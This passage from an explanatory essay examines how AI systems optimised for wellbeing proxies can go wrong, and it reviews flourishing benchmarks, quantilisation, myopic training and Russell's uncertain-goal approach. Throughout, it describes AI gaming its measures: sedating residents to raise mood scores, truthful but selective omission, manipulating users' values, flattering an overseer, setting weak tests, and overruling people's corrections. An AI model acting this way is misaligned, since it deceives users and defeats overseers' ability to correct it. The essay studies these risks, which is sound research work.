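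*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking early signs of long-term flourishing, a broad term for a life that goes well in many respects. These signs include people's sense of autonomy, competence and connection with others, and whether an AI helps with a task in a way that teaches the person to do it alone. Researchers can test what someone has learned by checking whether they can do the task without the AI, which makes learning harder to fake than a feeling. But an AI rewarded for what people learn could favour quick learners and easy tasks, or insist on teaching someone who only wanted the task done.

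### Benchmarks for flourishing

Developers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 1,229 questions on seven subjects: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Some questions have correct answers. For the others, language models acting as experts grade the tested model's answers.

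The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven results, which is the seventh root of their product. A model with 90 on six subjects and 10 on the last would have an ordinary average of 79 but a geometric mean of 66, because a serious weakness lowers the geometric mean more. The best of the 28 models, OpenAI's o3, scored 72.

The same formula gives the lowest-scoring subject extra influence, so it matters who chose the subjects. Hilliard and colleagues took six from the work of Tyler VanderWeele at Harvard and added faith, although VanderWeele regards religious community as a route to flourishing, not one of its main components. o3 scored 43 on faith; without that subject, its total would have been 78. Ten more points for faith would raise its total about twice as much as ten more for finances. A developer trying to raise the score would therefore have an incentive to bring religion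 into answers about other subjects, such as pensions.

The AI graders were also lenient. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, got 23% of the factual health questions right, about the same as guessing. Yet the graders gave its written health answers a score of 88, compared with 92 for o3. A model can give sensible general advice without detailed medical knowledge, but training it on these grades alone would do little to reward that knowledge.

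A newer benchmark, ImpactBench, examines whole conversations. *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) dates the benchmark's launch to October 2026. According to MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, it has 809 metrics, each describing one good or bad behaviour. A simulated user with a hidden aim pressures the model over several turns, and an AI judge decides whether the behaviour occurred. In one conversation, a model began by asking a student for her own ideas and ended by giving her a thesis, an outline and a complete essay.

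In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues tested ten models across 48,540 conversations. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of tests but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%. They did worst at supporting people's own learning, and they differed much more in avoiding harm than in being helpful. Outside experts reviewed a sample of cases, and a majority of the experts agreed with the AI judge 83.3% of the time.

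ImpactBench names no overall winner, so developers have no single number to maximise. But it publishes its metrics and transcripts, which helps developers train for the tests and critics check them. MIT Media Lab itself calls the metrics "behavioral proxies", because passing a test of support for people's agency does not show that anyone becomes more independent.

Results can also depend on the instructions a model receives. HumaneBench, a 2025 benchmark, tested 15 models with 800 prompts on topics such as body image and unhealthy attachment. Rumage (2025) reports that most chatbots behaved well by default but were easy to steer into manipulative or harmful answers. Only four kept their safeguards under pressure, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being*. A model's good default score is therefore weak evidence that a companion app built on it will behave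 well when the app's maker has added its own instructions.

Van der Maden and colleagues want designers to choose measures with the people affected and to keep revising them. They repeat the criticism that Facebook and YouTube did not consult those people when adopting measures meant to reflect wellbeing. ImpactBench already accepts proposals from teachers, clinicians and people with relevant experience. Users may name harms that designers had not thought of, and regular revision gives an optimiser less time to exploit a flaw. But revision also makes scores from different years hard to compare, and volunteers may not resemble other users. A system that talks to people every day could also influence what they ask it to measure.

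### Searching less hard

An optimiser can satisfice, or stop at a result that is good enough. Manheim thinks salespeople have less reason to steal credit from colleagues if they get a bonus for reaching a target than if they are rewarded for every extra sale. Limits can have odd effects, though. When regulators capped the hours that airline crews may work, airlines tried to get as close to the cap as possible, so some crews may now work more than before. A target also doesn't restrict the method, so it would not rule out electrodes.

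Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed quantilisation, a method that also restricts how the optimiser reaches a high score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a machine that tries to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. Quantilisation starts from the actions that trusted people ordinarily take. The machine ranks these actions by score, keeps the top 10%, say, and picks one of those at random.

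In a hypothetical nursing home, ordinary carers make 10,000 visits to residents. In 9,000 of them, the carer stays briefly, the resident's mood scores 5 and the true benefit is 1. In 999, the carer stays for a long talk, the score is 8 and the benefit is 3. In one, the carer heavily sedates the resident, who looks perfectly calm and scores 10, but the true benefit is −50.

| How the machine chooses a visit | Average score | Average true benefit |
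|---|---|---|
| At random from all visits | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| At random from the top 10% | 8.0 | 2.9 |
| The highest score | 10 | −50 |

In the exact definition from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), each action above the cut-off gets its ordinary probability divided by the fraction kept, so with a fraction of 10% no action becomes more than ten times as likely. The average harm from a single choice is therefore at most ten times what ordinary carers cause, whichever actions the score gets wrong. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. The pick is very likely to be safe even if nobody has inspected any of the apples.

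Ten times the ordinary harm can still be a lot. In a home with 300 visits a day, ordinary carers would sedate someone about once a month, and the quantiliser would do so about every three days. If a disaster takes three unusual steps in a row and each becomes ten times as likely, the disaster can become a thousand times as likely. A capable machine may also have a far larger effect than a carer who does the same thing. Writing a short computer program is an ordinary action, but a program that searches for the highest mood score would itself be a maximiser.

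*Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where a trusted set of actions would come from. Human behaviour is a natural source, but a machine limited to it could do little that people don't already do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, predicts that general limits on optimisation would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. The loss would matter most to a developer whose competitor didn't apply such limits.

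### Limits on what a system may do to people

Developers can forbid an AI to lie, however much a lie would raise its score. This rule is easier to state than a definition of happiness. But if six of the twenty important facts about a patient's treatment are cheering, an assistant scored on her mood could mention only those six without lying. A rule against misleading people would cover this, but somebody would have to judge which omissions mislead. A system can also switch methods when a rule blocks one, as Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot did.

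A rule against changing what people want would forbid teaching as well as manipulation. In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed that the machine instead score every possible future by the values people hold now. It would then gain nothing by making people easier to please, but it could still exploit any mistake in its model of their present values.

But some values should change. If a boy of fifteen cares only about football, judging his whole future by his present values would give him a life designed for a fifteen-year-old. The machine could update its record of his values every year. That would let him grow, but any influence the machine had on his values during the year would become part of the new standard. Many small changes, each acceptable by his values that year, could lead to a life he would have rejected at the start for good reasons.

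In 2022 Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed removing the reward for influencing people. The designers of a news feed, for example, would score it as if its readers' opinions had developed without it. Changing opinions would then not raise the feed's score. The feed might still change them as a side effect, because the method doesn't penalise influence. The designers would also need to estimate how opinions would have developed without the feed, which nobody can observe.

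Developers can also train an AI without rewarding it for the distant results of its actions. An AI rewarded for a user's satisfaction next month might learn to lower her expectations today. Her later satisfaction would not reinforce this if training scored each step only on its immediate result and an overseer's opinion of whether it was wise. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which this method prevented language models from learning multi-step tricks. In one, a model wrote the tests for a program before writing the program, so it could have made its later work easier by setting weak tests. But the overseer's approval is also a proxy, and an AI can win it in a single step through flattery.

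### A machine that is unsure of its goal

The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks the basic mistake is to give a machine a fixed goal. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes that machines should aim to satisfy people's preferences, start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and treat people's behaviour as evidence of them. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues had described this idea in 2016 as a game in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows.

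Suppose a machine is deciding whether to move a widower to a flat near his daughter. It estimates a 60% chance that the move would be good for him, worth 10, and a 40% chance that it would be bad, worth −10. Moving him without asking has an expected value of 2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If he always knows what is good for him, asking first has an expected value of 6, because he will refuse the move whenever it would be bad. The machine therefore has a reason to let him stop it, which a machine that only counts smiles would lack. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues proved a general version of this argument for letting a person stop the machine.

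People make mistakes, which weakens the result. If the widower gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, asking is worth 3, which is still better than acting alone. At 40%, the machine gains nothing by asking. In this example, it should ask only if he is wrong less often than it estimates it would be. A machine that put its own chance of being right at 95% would overrule a man who is right 90% of the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky has objected that uncertainty protects people only as long as the machine remains uncertain. Once it has learned all it estimates it can from them, their protests no longer change its decisions, even if it started from a false assumption.

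Behaviour is also ambiguous evidence of what people want. A smoker who buys cigarettes may want to smoke, or may want to stop and be failing. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that observing more behaviour can't settle which is true without assumptions about how people's choices depart from what they want, and that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help. A machine observing people who had learned to want little, like the widows in Amartya Sen's example, might infer that they needed little. A machine that can influence what people do can also change the evidence it learns from.

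Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also applied the idea to written goals. Their machine treats a stated goal as evidence of what the designers wanted in the situations they had in mind. Designers who reward smiles are presumably thinking of ordinary ones, so the reward is weak evidence of whether they want smiles on paralysed faces, and a cautious machine would avoid producing them. It might also avoid a new treatment for depression because nobody had mentioned it. The machine has to recognise that a situation is new, which is difficult if it already counts tiny smileys as faces.

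### Letting people pursue their own happiness

All these remedies keep an optimiser that tries to satisfy people. *Should National Happiness be Maximized?* (Frey and Stutzer, 2006) argues that governments should not maximise happiness at all, and should instead improve the processes through which people express what they want, so that people can pursue their own ideas of a good life. *The Use of Happiness Research for Public Policy* (Frey and Stutzer, 2011) treats happiness research as advice for citizens. People who learn that they overrate the pleasure of new possessions and underrate time with friends might vote to limit working hours.

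Their evidence comes partly from Switzerland, where people in cantons with stronger rights to propose laws and vote on them report higher life satisfaction. Cantons differ in other ways, and the researchers could adjust for only some of these differences. But the link is stronger for Swiss citizens than for resident foreigners, who live under the same laws but cannot vote. This suggests that people value taking part in decisions as well as the results.

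Stutzer also cites an experiment by Benjamin Olken in which 49 Indonesian villages were randomly assigned to choose a development project either through representatives or by a direct vote of all the villagers. The two methods led to similar projects, but villagers who had voted directly were much more satisfied with the choice and more likely to think it fair. Stutzer complains that a government which maximises survey scores reduces citizens to "metric stations". But a government that wanted only the satisfaction could hold votes on questions it had already settled.

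Votes are proxies too. Frey and Stutzer assume that politicians are as self-interested as anyone else and that the need for re-election constrains them. A politician who maximises votes will look for whatever wins them, including promises nobody can check.

Anthropic and OpenAI similarly tell their models to help people pursue their own aims. Laukkonen and colleagues would let users decide how far this help goes. Some users might want an AI that only follows instructions, and others might want one that holds them to their long-term plans, but Laukkonen and colleagues object to a company choosing those plans for its users. An AI that only follows instructions has no reason of its own to drug anybody, but its developers still need to check during training whether it did what a person wanted. The easiest way is to ask whether that person is satisfied.

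Support for autonomy is no easier to measure. If developers ask people how free they feel, a system can make them feel free without giving them more freedom. If they count the options people have, it can add options that barely differ, such as forty similar insurance policies. If they count how often people reject its advice, it can give bad advice so that people reject it more often.

Elections and instructions have one practical advantage over a fixed happiness score because people can revise their choices. Villagers who regret their choice of project can vote differently next time, and a user can give an assistant new instructions or stop using it. But people first have to notice that something is wrong, and an assistant they consult about most decisions can influence whether they notice.
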